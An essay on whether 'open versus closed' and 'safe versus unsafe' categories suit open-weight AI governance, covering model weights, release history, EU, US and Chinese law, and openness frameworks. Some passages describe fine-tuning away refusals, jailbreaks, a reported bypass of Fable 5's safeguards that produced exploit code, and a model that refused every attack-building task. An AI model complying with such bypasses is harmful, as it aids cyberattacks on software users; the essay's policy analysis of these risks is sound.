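# Open or closed, safe or unsafe: do these categories fit the governance of open-weight AI?

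## Open weights and the two pairs of categories

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight AI model, which are the numbers it learned in training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and other people use the model through an app or an API, a hosted interface that takes requests from software. Lawmakers, companies and campaigners have relied on this distinction for years, usually alongside a second one between safe and unsafe models. For a while the two distinctions seemed to match, since a developer that thought a model was dangerous could keep it closed. They match less well now that anyone can download, alter and run models only months behind the best closed ones.

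### What weights are

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output by doing a great deal of arithmetic, and the weights are the fixed numbers in that arithmetic. Training sets them automatically, adjusting them over a vast number of examples until the outputs come close to what the developer wants, so the weights contain whatever the model has learned about grammar or chemistry. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, lists the weights as one component of a model, along with the architecture (the layout of the calculation), the training procedure and the data. The costly training run produces the weights, and a person who has them can run the model without repeating the training. A large model's weights fill a file of up to several hundred gigabytes, according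 to the trade newsletter AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*.

"Open-source" is a stricter label than "open-weight" because it also requires enough code and information about the data for others to study, modify and share the system freely. Most models that people call open source come without their training code and data.

### What a downloaded copy allows

Anyone with a copy of the weights can change them, mainly by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on new examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes, or a community on text in its own language. Fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of what the original training cost, and according to AI Central, some jobs take a few hours on a single high-end graphics processor. Users can also change a model without new data, by storing the weights less precisely so that it fits on smaller hardware, deleting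 the weights that matter least, or merging several models into one. People can use the same techniques to remove restraints that the developer trained into the model.

The holder of a copy can also run it anywhere. A bank can keep its customers' records on its own machines, and no supplier can withdraw the model. In June 2026, AI Central reported, Anthropic retired two Claude models from its API, and every application built on them had to move or break, whereas a downloaded model goes on working. The same privacy prevents the developer from seeing what users do. However, NTIA notes that big or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, so a court or regulator could often still approach the data centre's operator.

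The developer of an open-weight model also cannot take back a copy that someone has downloaded. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model's page, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant barrier to casual misuse. But anyone who saved the file can still pass it on. Mistral AI published its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Faults are harder to fix for the same reason. The provider of a closed model can correct a fault for all its users at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope that people switch.

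API users can also change how a closed model behaves. Some providers sell fine-tuning through the API, and many users have found "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. But all this happens on the provider's computers, where the provider can inspect the job, refuse it and close the account.

### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around them

Developers protect models with two kinds of safeguards. Model-level safeguards are part of the weights. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, or leaves hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Deployment-level safeguards are measures the host runs around the model, such as filters on prompts and outputs, monitoring for suspicious patterns of use, and account bans.

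Suppose someone asks for help growing a dangerous pathogen. On a well-run closed service, a filter may block the request before it reaches the model. If not, the model may refuse, or a second filter may block its answer. The service may also close the person's account after several such attempts. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past such safeguards at a high rate, but each attempt carries some risk of discovery. With a downloaded copy, the only obstacles left are in the weights, and the person can try to fine-tune the refusals away as often as necessary, with nobody watching.

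Deployment-level safeguards belong to the service that runs a model rather than to the model itself. A company that hosts an open-weight model can use the same filters as a closed provider, while a careless provider of a closed model may use hardly any. Two people using the same weights can have very different protection, which makes it awkward to call the weights themselves safe.

### From GPT-2 to Llama

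The argument over releasing weights goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced a text generator named GPT-2. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the model had 1.5 billion parameters (for practical purposes, weights) and could write coherent paragraphs. Because the company worried that people would use it for misleading news, impersonation and spam, it withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code, and published a much smaller version. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, called the decision unusual in a field that routinely shared its models. He wrote that academic researchers in language processing reacted mostly badly, and that some thought the model was nothing special and suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity.

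OpenAI then improvised what it called a staged release, publishing successively larger versions and studying the effects of each before the next. It released a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Outside partners ran tests during this period. In a Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of the three larger models' text at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, and OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that they could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist positions. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" but conceded that it could not know of every threat.

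By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so the full model was already within reach of others, though none had yet published one of that size. OpenAI mainly asked how much each step of the release would add to what people could already do, not whether the model was safe or unsafe. That question is close to what policy papers now call marginal risk. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was producing one.

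Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), published on 24 February, announced a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, available under a noncommercial licence to researchers whom the company approved case by case. Within two weeks someone had posted a download link to the message board 4chan, and copies spread by torrent. Meta told CyberScoop that its release strategy still balanced "responsibility and openness". According to Fortune (2023), critics of open release warned that bad actors could now tamper with a powerful model, while supporters of open research hoped that the leak would push developers to build proper safeguards.

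In July Meta made the successor, Llama 2, free for research and commercial use, Confino (2023) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*. The headline uses "open source" loosely, since Llama licences carry restrictions that open-source software does not. In five months one model family had gone from restricted to leaked to deliberately public. The leak, which nobody at Meta chose, shows that a developer has to work to keep a model closed and can fail.

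### Two documents from July 2024

In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden told the Commerce Department to study AI models with widely available weights. The department's NTIA gathered 332 public comments and reported in July 2024. It looked at marginal risk, the risk that open release adds beyond that of existing technology, including closed models. NTIA found the evidence too thin either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, so it recommended that the government monitor a set of risks, measure how long open models take to match closed ones, and be ready to restrict access if the evidence changed. This plan has a weakness, which NTIA admitted. Evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after somebody had built or released the model, which is too late if the model's weights are open.

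A week earlier, the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, had published a statement by eighteen people from AI companies, universities and civil society who had met in Italy that April. In *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) wrote that it was "no longer accurate or productive" to treat weight release as a fight between rigid pro-open and anti-open camps. They agreed that open and closed models both have legitimate uses and will coexist. They also agreed that releasing weights tends to increase both a model's benefits and its harms, and that the harms can be irrevocable and very hard to monitor. They knew of no compelling evidence that a major company had released an open model that it clearly should not have. But they thought slower or narrower release might be warranted for a select subset of models, perhaps including a few current ones and an unknown number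 of future ones.

The signatories said that they spoke only for themselves. Their paper is good evidence that experts of different leanings could agree on a text, and weaker evidence about legislatures or the public. If most models may be open and a select subset may not, someone still has to decide which models are in the subset, which brings back the question of which models are safe. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) raises the same question. It rejects the choice between open and closed and argues that openness should depend on "demonstrated safety", which makes the distinction between safe and unsafe more important.

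### Why the question sharpened in 2026

In 2024 the select subset could still seem mostly a matter for later. By 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model matched a score that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier, by the count in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Meanwhile, several developers had begun adding safeguards to new models because, as Bengio and colleagues record, tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Any safeguards that run on the host's systems are not included when someone downloads the weights. Companies had also stopped fitting the open and closed labels. OpenAI published open weights in August 2025 for the first time since GPT-2, and Meta released its first closed model in April 2026. In July 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, set off a debate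 in Silicon Valley over whether the United States should ban Chinese open models (Feng, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, 2026). Washington considered a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The camps that the Carnegie group had seen dissolving had therefore returned, at least in politics, and were now divided along national lines.

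### A yardstick for categories

To judge whether the two pairs still help, one needs some idea of what a category is for. The standard proposed here comes from none of the works above. A category is useful for governance to the extent that it meets four conditions:

1. It groups like cases, meaning cases that are alike in the respect the rule cares about.
2. Someone can establish which side a case falls on when the decision is due.
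3. The answer stays true afterwards, for as long as the rule relies on it.
4. It connects to a lever that someone holds, so that a person or body can act on the answer.

Beer shows how this works. Many countries tax and license drinks by alcoholic strength. A glass of 5% beer has about the same effect on the drinker as a glass of 5% cider, so the category groups similar cases. The brewer can measure the strength before the beer leaves the brewery. A sealed bottle will still be 5% a month later, and hardly any buyers will distil it into something stronger at home. Regulators can tax the brewer, require the shop to check customers' ages, and revoke its licence.

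The category "drinks that will lead to harm" would fit the law's purpose much more closely than strength does, but it would be useless because no cashier can tell which bottles those are. Sorting drinks by the colour of the glass would meet every condition except the first. Strength is a compromise, and it leaves gaps because someone can drink the same beer with dinner or before driving. The law covers that gap with a second category, the alcohol in the driver's blood, which the police can measure at another time and act on.

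At first glance, the two pairs have nearly opposite faults. Anyone can check whether a model's weights are public, and once they are, they stay public. Closed status is less durable, as the LLaMA leak shows. The developer has strong control over a model until release and little afterwards. But the open category groups very different models together. Among the ten open-weight text models most downloaded from Hugging Face in July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found some about 400 times the size of others, and a rule for open-weight models as such would treat them all the same. Safe and unsafe sort models by what people care about, but a tester has to find the dangerous ability before release, and someone else can later retrain a copy of a model that refused every harmful request at release.

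## What the categories decide in current law and policy

In law, openness mostly works as an exemption that frees developers who publish a model's weights from some duties others must meet. No major jurisdiction allows only open or only closed AI models. Legislators use proxies for danger, most often the amount of computation used in training, and rarely use "safe" and "unsafe" as legal categories.

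These rules are easier to judge when applied to a real model, such as GLM-5.2, whose weights the Beijing company Z.ai published on 16 June 2026. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models for the government. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released.

### The European exemption

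The European Union's AI Act treats finished products, which it calls AI systems, separately from the models inside them. Article 2(12) exempts systems released under a free and open-source licence unless they are high-risk, do something the Act prohibits, or come under its transparency rules, for instance because they talk to people. An open-source spelling checker is therefore exempt, but an open-source tool that ranks job applicants is not, because recruitment counts as high-risk.

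The exemption for general-purpose models such as GLM-5.2 is much narrower. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of these models must normally keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties (Article 53(2)) and from appointing a representative (Article 54(6)), but they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the training summary. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the exemption still appears in the European Commission's *Article 53*, an online edition of the text as it stood on 27 July.

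To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. The provider doesn't have to publish the training data or code. The Act's definition of open source is therefore looser than the usual one, but stricter than "open-weight" because it requires these licence terms.

The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, explain which licences count as open source. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, in *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?*, a licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires a further licence once a product passes a certain number of users. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires a further licence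 above 700 million monthly users, so Llama 3.1 is not open source for this purpose, even though anyone can download it. A licence can still qualify if it requires people who pass the model on to keep the same copyright terms.

The provider also must not charge for the model. Putting it in an open repository does not in itself count as charging, according to the Act's recitals (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, another law firm). GLM-5.2 has the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in use, as Willison (2026) noted in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. Z.ai also sells subscriptions to the model, but people can download and use the weights without one. GLM-5.2 therefore seems to meet the conditions, although the Commission's guidelines are not binding and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision.

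The exemption does not apply if a model presents "systemic risk", which depends on whether its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual steps of arithmetic. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks if a model meets this threshold, but it can argue that the model is still less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

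The provider of a systemic-risk model must test it (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. These duties apply whether or not the weights are open, although protecting weights from theft serves little purpose once they are published. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce all these rules with fines. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

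A common rule of thumb helps to show where a model falls:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

*C* is the number of operations in training, *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word), and *D* is the number of tokens it processes in training. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. That model uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well over the threshold, and the presumption applies. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released five months later, did at least as well on most standard tests. But it uses only 37 billion of its weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold, so the presumption doesn't apply.

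By Willison's account, GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights and uses 40 billion at a time, so it would cross the threshold at about 42 trillion tokens, counting all rounds of training. Below that, GLM-5.2 would keep its exemption until the Commission designated it, even though it was the best open-weight model of its day. Z.ai would still need a copyright policy and a training summary, but not a representative in the EU. For foreign open-weight models, the exemption therefore leaves the regulator with no one in the EU it can easily reach.

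### American rules on paper

The United States came closer than the EU to regulating models solely by whether they were open or closed. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published an export rule that put model weights on the control list for the first time. The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for some allied recipients. Published weights needed no licence at any size, because the bureau thought the economic and social benefits of open models outweighed their risks for now.

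The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The bureau reasoned that nobody planning an attack would bother to divert a closed model if a better one could be downloaded for free. NTIA had used the same reasoning about marginal risk six months earlier. The exemption would have made controls on closed models depend on progress in open ones, since each improvement in open models would have exempted more closed models.

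On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it. If the rule had survived, GLM-5.2, which was released in Beijing, would have fallen outside it. The release would also have loosened US controls, because American developers could have exported closed models weaker than GLM-5.2 without a licence.

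The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, treated open models as a strategic asset. It promised developers and researchers a supportive environment, including better access to computing power, and let developers decide whether to publish weights. The plan also asked the Commerce Department to evaluate leading models, including Chinese ones. It imposed no duties on developers that published their weights.

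Two states have passed laws on the largest models, and neither exempts open ones. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model and report serious safety incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights counts. Openness makes one small difference, which is that the framework has to cover security only for unreleased weights. As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

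GLM-5.2 almost certainly falls outside both laws. It uses 40 billion weights per token, so Z.ai would have had to train it on more than 400 trillion tokens to pass 10^26 operations, many times what developers normally use. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was $105 million, according to CAISI, about a fifth of the amount that triggers the heavier duties. The model is excluded because of scale, and a large enough open release by Meta or OpenAI would be covered. Both laws therefore treat open and closed models more fairly than the 2025 export rule did. But because they use compute to identify dangerous models, they can miss one that reaches high capability with little compute, as can happen under Europe's rules.

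### The order of 12 June 2026

None of these rules gave the federal government a routine way to stop a model's release. In June 2026 it used export controls instead. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known American use of such powers for this purpose.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software.

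On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that the letter gave no details of the security concern. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

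Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, the successor to Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6. Every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own smaller models. If Anthropic's account is right, foreign users who had just lost access to Fable 5 could immediately get the same behaviour from a Chinese model.

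Most of the public account comes from Anthropic, which wanted the recall reversed, and the government has not published its evidence. Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. It also argued that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would halt new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to every developer.

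Z.ai offered GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service on Saturday 13 June and published the weights on Tuesday 16 June. Some accounts conflate the two dates. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, dates the release to one day after the order, which is true for paying subscribers, but the public could not download the model until four days after the order. Developers take months to prepare such a model, so the order cannot have caused the release, but it did give Z.ai a receptive audience. In the model's documentation, quoted by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Z.ai promised "no regional limits, technical access without borders".

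On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

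In 18 days, the government found a fault, forced the product off the market and got a repair that reached every user at once. It could do this only because Anthropic is an American company and the model was closed. No similar order could have recalled GLM-5.2 after 16 June.

### How close GLM-5.2 came

Some early comparisons of the two releases were favorable to GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported a week after the release that GLM-5.2 could match Claude Opus 4.8 at agentic work, meaning tasks in which a model acts over many steps. CAISI ran its own tests and found a clear gap.

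| CAISI's test (score in %) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on known browser flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

Mythos Preview was an earlier model, from April 2026, and CAISI did not test Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in this assessment. All four models score so high on the science questions that the test barely separates them. GLM-5.2 trails all three American models on both hacking tests, the kind of work that had worried the government, and trails them further at rewriting programs. CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *How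 Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* similarly puts GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models.

Two other tests compared GLM-5.2 with Fable 5 directly. Willison reported that GLM-5.2 ranked second to Fable 5 in web-design ability. The DeepLearning.AI article gives Fable 5 an Elo rating of 1,587 and GLM-5.2 one of 1,266 on a test of producing business documents. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of that size means that judges would prefer Fable 5's document about 86% of the time.

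The boldest claim was that GLM-5.2 had equalled Mythos at security work. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, traced this claim to a cybersecurity research firm's findings, reported in The Wall Street Journal. In his reading, GLM-5.2 could find many of the same vulnerabilities as Mythos, but so could several other public models. Mythos differed in being able to chain vulnerabilities into a working attack and carry it out alone, and he saw no sign that GLM-5.2 could do that. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* also supports a modest reading. In one test of detecting a common type of access flaw, GLM-5.2 scored 39%, against 37% and 28% for two set-ups of Anthropic's coding tool, but a purpose-built system scored between 53% and 61%.

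So whether GLM-5.2 made the order pointless depends on what the order was meant to prevent. If the government was worried about the behaviour in Amazon's report, the order achieved almost nothing, since weaker models could already do the same. GLM-5.2 did not even need a bypass, as it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building attacks on a browser. If the government was worried that someone might unlock the full abilities of Mythos 5, keeping foreigners away from the model did deny them something, because GLM-5.2 was no substitute. But according to Anthropic, the technique in Amazon's report came nowhere near unlocking those abilities.

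### Washington after the order

According to Kahn, what remained after the restrictions were lifted was essentially a licensing system for the most advanced models, though officials denied it was one and seemed to invent its rules as they went along. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI was also asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The administration had issued an executive order on advanced AI and security on 2 June, and by early July it was reportedly working with the leading companies on voluntary standards for cyber risk. A developer that met these standards could reasonably expect no objection to a release.

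The voluntary review that followed covers certain closed models. It does not yet cover open ones, according to a single news report, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. If the report is right, the government examines the models it could still restrict after release and skips those it could not. This looks backwards, because the days before an open-weight model's release are the last chance to act on a bad result. Washington has little hold over Z.ai, but it could ask American developers of open models to take part on the same terms as their closed rivals, even without making tests compulsory.

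The administration has turned to trade measures against Chinese developers. In July 2026 it accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of American models, which means training its own model on their outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List were possible responses, as Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. American firms need a licence to supply companies on that list with controlled goods and technology. Listing can make it harder for a developer to train new models, but it does not stop anyone from downloading those already released. The Commerce Department put Z.ai, then named Zhipu, on the list in January 2025, and the company still published GLM-5.2 seventeen months later.

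These measures also depend little on whether a model is dangerous. They would apply to a harmless distilled model but not to a dangerous one that a Chinese company had trained entirely on its own. In American policy towards China, "open" has partly come to mean "Chinese", and the complaint is about intellectual property as much as safety.

### China

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, whether or not the model's weights are open. Providers are responsible for what their services produce, and a service that could sway public opinion needs a security assessment and must register its algorithm with the authorities. The rules cover Z.ai's own chatbot when it serves the Chinese public, but not weights that a foreign company downloads and runs abroad. In terms of the safeguards described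 earlier, Beijing mainly regulates deployment, and mainly for political content.

That leaves the release of weights to the government's discretion. On 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping said that countries should "encourage open source and openness". Graham Webster, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that this was not the firm commitment to open weights that some listeners heard. The phrase goes back to a national AI plan of 2017, before today's language models existed. Xi's next point was the need to "ensure security and controllability", and near the end he called for better measures against loss of control. The 2023 measures contain the same pairing, in a promise to give equal weight to development and security. Mandarin generally uses one word for both safety and security, so Chinese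 texts distinguish less clearly than Western policy between unsafe models and threats to the state.

Webster concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the risks and benefits of open models. It can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so officials must have found the risks of GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 acceptable. He thought the benefits were considerable. Open models put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, attract investors and staff to young companies, and undercut American rivals on price. They also suit firms short of advanced chips, because users supply their own computing power.

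He doubted that fear of dissidents would change this policy. The strongest models need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, and anyone who used one to organise opposition would still have to reach people through closely monitored platforms. He thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests were more likely to change the policy.

In late July there were reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open weights. Uren found them believable because he doubted that the government would long tolerate increasingly powerful models with removable safeguards. Under such restrictions, Z.ai could still sell a closed service at home while refusing foreign customers. But it could not keep published weights inside China, so an export licence for open weights would in practice be permission to publish them at all.

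Moonshot had already released Kimi K3's weights when Webster wrote in mid-August, so the reports had not stopped that release. Z.ai was already becoming more careful. DeepLearning.AI reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* that Z.ai announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested it. The 2023 measures do not require such a delay.

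## Degrees of openness and the line at weight release

While Z.ai was holding back GLM-5.3's weights, neither "open" nor "closed" quite described the model, partly because "open" covers several choices. A developer decides whether to publish the weights, the training data, the code and the documentation, and chooses a licence for whatever it publishes. The developer also chooses the model's size, which affects what hardware users need to run it.

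Each part of a release lets people do something different. Weights let a hospital run a model and fine-tune it. Documentation, such as a model card (a short account of what a model is for and where it fails), helps the hospital decide whether to do so. Training code shows an engineer how the developer built the model, and training data lets researchers trace the model's behaviour to its origins. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes a study of Olmo, a language model from the non-profit institute Ai2. Researchers added new information to the training data and watched the model memorise and forget it, which they could not have done with the weights alone.

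### Ladders, classes and a matrix

One influential scheme puts all these choices on a single ladder. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of access:

1. fully closed, like Google's image generator Imagen at the time
2. gradual or staged release, like GPT-2
3. hosted access through a simple interface, like the image generator Midjourney
4. access through an API, like the original GPT-3
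5. downloadable
6. fully open, meaning downloadable with every component, including the training data

When a system is released more openly, outsiders can study it more easily, but the developer has more difficulty controlling its risks. The levels of openness do not all measure the same thing, though. Staged release describes timing, and Solaiman notes that GPT-2, which began as a staged release, would now count as downloadable. The levels also have no obvious place for a developer that publishes its training data but withholds the weights.

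Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma think the single ladder is left over from ordinary software, where access to the source code settled most questions. In *Unbundling AI Openness*, they propose a matrix instead, with separate entries for data, weights, source code, documentation, infrastructure and safety mechanisms, each of which can be more or less open. They borrow the word "unbundling" from telecoms regulation, which forced telephone companies to let competitors use parts of their networks separately. The matrix describes releases more accurately than a ladder does, but it allows very many combinations. Nobel and colleagues pick out five typical ones, and these form something much like a ladder, running from "fully open" to "fully closed".

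White, Haddad and colleagues list 17 components of a model release in *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) and sort releases into three classes by which components they include. Class III, the lowest, requires the architecture, the final weights and basic documentation. Class II adds the code for training, running and testing the model. Class I adds the training data, the code that prepared it, a detailed research paper and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. A release must contain every required component of a class, each under a suitable open licence. This avoids a weakness of projects that add up points for openness. A model with public data and private weights could get the same total as one with public weights and private data, although people can do very different things with the two.

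White, Haddad and colleagues also separate completeness, meaning how many components a developer publishes, from openness, meaning how freely the licences let people use them. Solaiman puts BLOOM, a multilingual model that more than a thousand researchers built together, at the fully open end of her ladder, which is based on what people can access. But *The Model Openness Framework* classes BLOOM only as "source-available", because its licence restricts certain uses.

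Safeguards fit awkwardly into all of these schemes. In February 2024 Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than forty researchers, developers and campaigners to discuss what "open" should mean in AI. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the model (its data, code and weights) from the whole system, which also includes the user interface, logs and hardware. It treats safeguards as an attribute of the whole system, so a customer cannot tell from the openness of a model's weights what filters surround it. The framework describes these differences but deliberately sets no threshold for calling a model open.

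### The quarrel over training data

The Open Source Initiative, which keeps the standard list of open-source software licences, sets a threshold for calling an AI system open source. Under version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", which means enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer does not have to publish the data itself.

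The security expert Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, objected that training data is a neural network's source code, so a definition that leaves it out makes no sense. He suspected that companies wanted the open-source label without giving up their secrets. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* replies that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily start from its training data. This is true of fine-tuning, which starts from the finished weights. But a researcher who wants to know whether the answers to a test were in the training data needs to see the data. The two sides are mostly defending different freedoms, one to modify a model and the other to study it. Schneier also accepted that some partially open models deserve their own definition, including those trained with methods that keep private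 data private.

In May 2026, digital ministers of the G7 countries adopted labels that go some way towards a compromise. The G7 (2026) document states that openness "is not binary" and defines four degrees of it:

- **Weights Available AI** comes with weights and the code to run them, under a licence that restricts use.
- **Open Weights AI** has the same parts under an open-source licence.
- **Open Source AI** adds the training code and the training data, except for data that the developer cannot legally or technically share, which it must describe instead.
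- **Open Source AI with Open Data** includes all the training data.

The Open Source Initiative helped draft the G7's non-binding labels, but they are stricter than its own definition. A developer that withholds its data for commercial reasons can meet that definition by describing the data thoroughly, but cannot use the "Open Source AI" label.

In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), the computer scientist James Landay calls the release of weights alone "open distribution". His institute's standard for true openness is Class I of the framework by White, Haddad and colleagues. Their 2024 paper lists the training datasets themselves as a required component, but the institute would accept a well-documented account of the data instead. People who cite the same standard can therefore disagree about which models meet it.

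### Three releases compared

The table below applies the schemes to three models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an older Anthropic model that was available only as a hosted service. GLM-5.2 represents the usual open-weight release, which the Open Source Initiative describes as leaving out the training data and code. Olmo 3, which Ai2 released in November 2025, is the most open of the three. Ai2 (2025) published the full training dataset of 5.9 trillion tokens, and according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, the release also included the code, intermediate checkpoints, training logs and a technical report.

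| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GLM-5.2 | Olmo 3 (32 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Private | Public | Public, with checkpoints |
| Training data | Private | Private | Public |
| Training code | Private | Private | Public |
| Documentation | Some | Some | Extensive |
| Legal terms | Terms of service | MIT licence | Apache 2.0 licence |
| Hardware the user needs | None beyond an ordinary computer | About 12 large graphics processors | One large graphics processor |
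| Solaiman's level | API | Downloadable | Fully open |
| Model Openness Framework | No class | Class III at most | Class I, if every part has an open licence |
| G7 label | None | Open Weights | Open Source with Open Data |

The hardware figures are estimates. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Beyond Release* that running a model takes about 20% more memory than its weights occupy. At one byte per weight, GLM-5.2's 753 billion weights need about 904 gigabytes. That requires twelve processors with 80 gigabytes each, which cost about $300,000 at early-2025 prices, excluding servers and electricity. At two bytes per weight, Olmo 3 needs about 77 gigabytes and just fits on one of these processors, which costs about $25,000.

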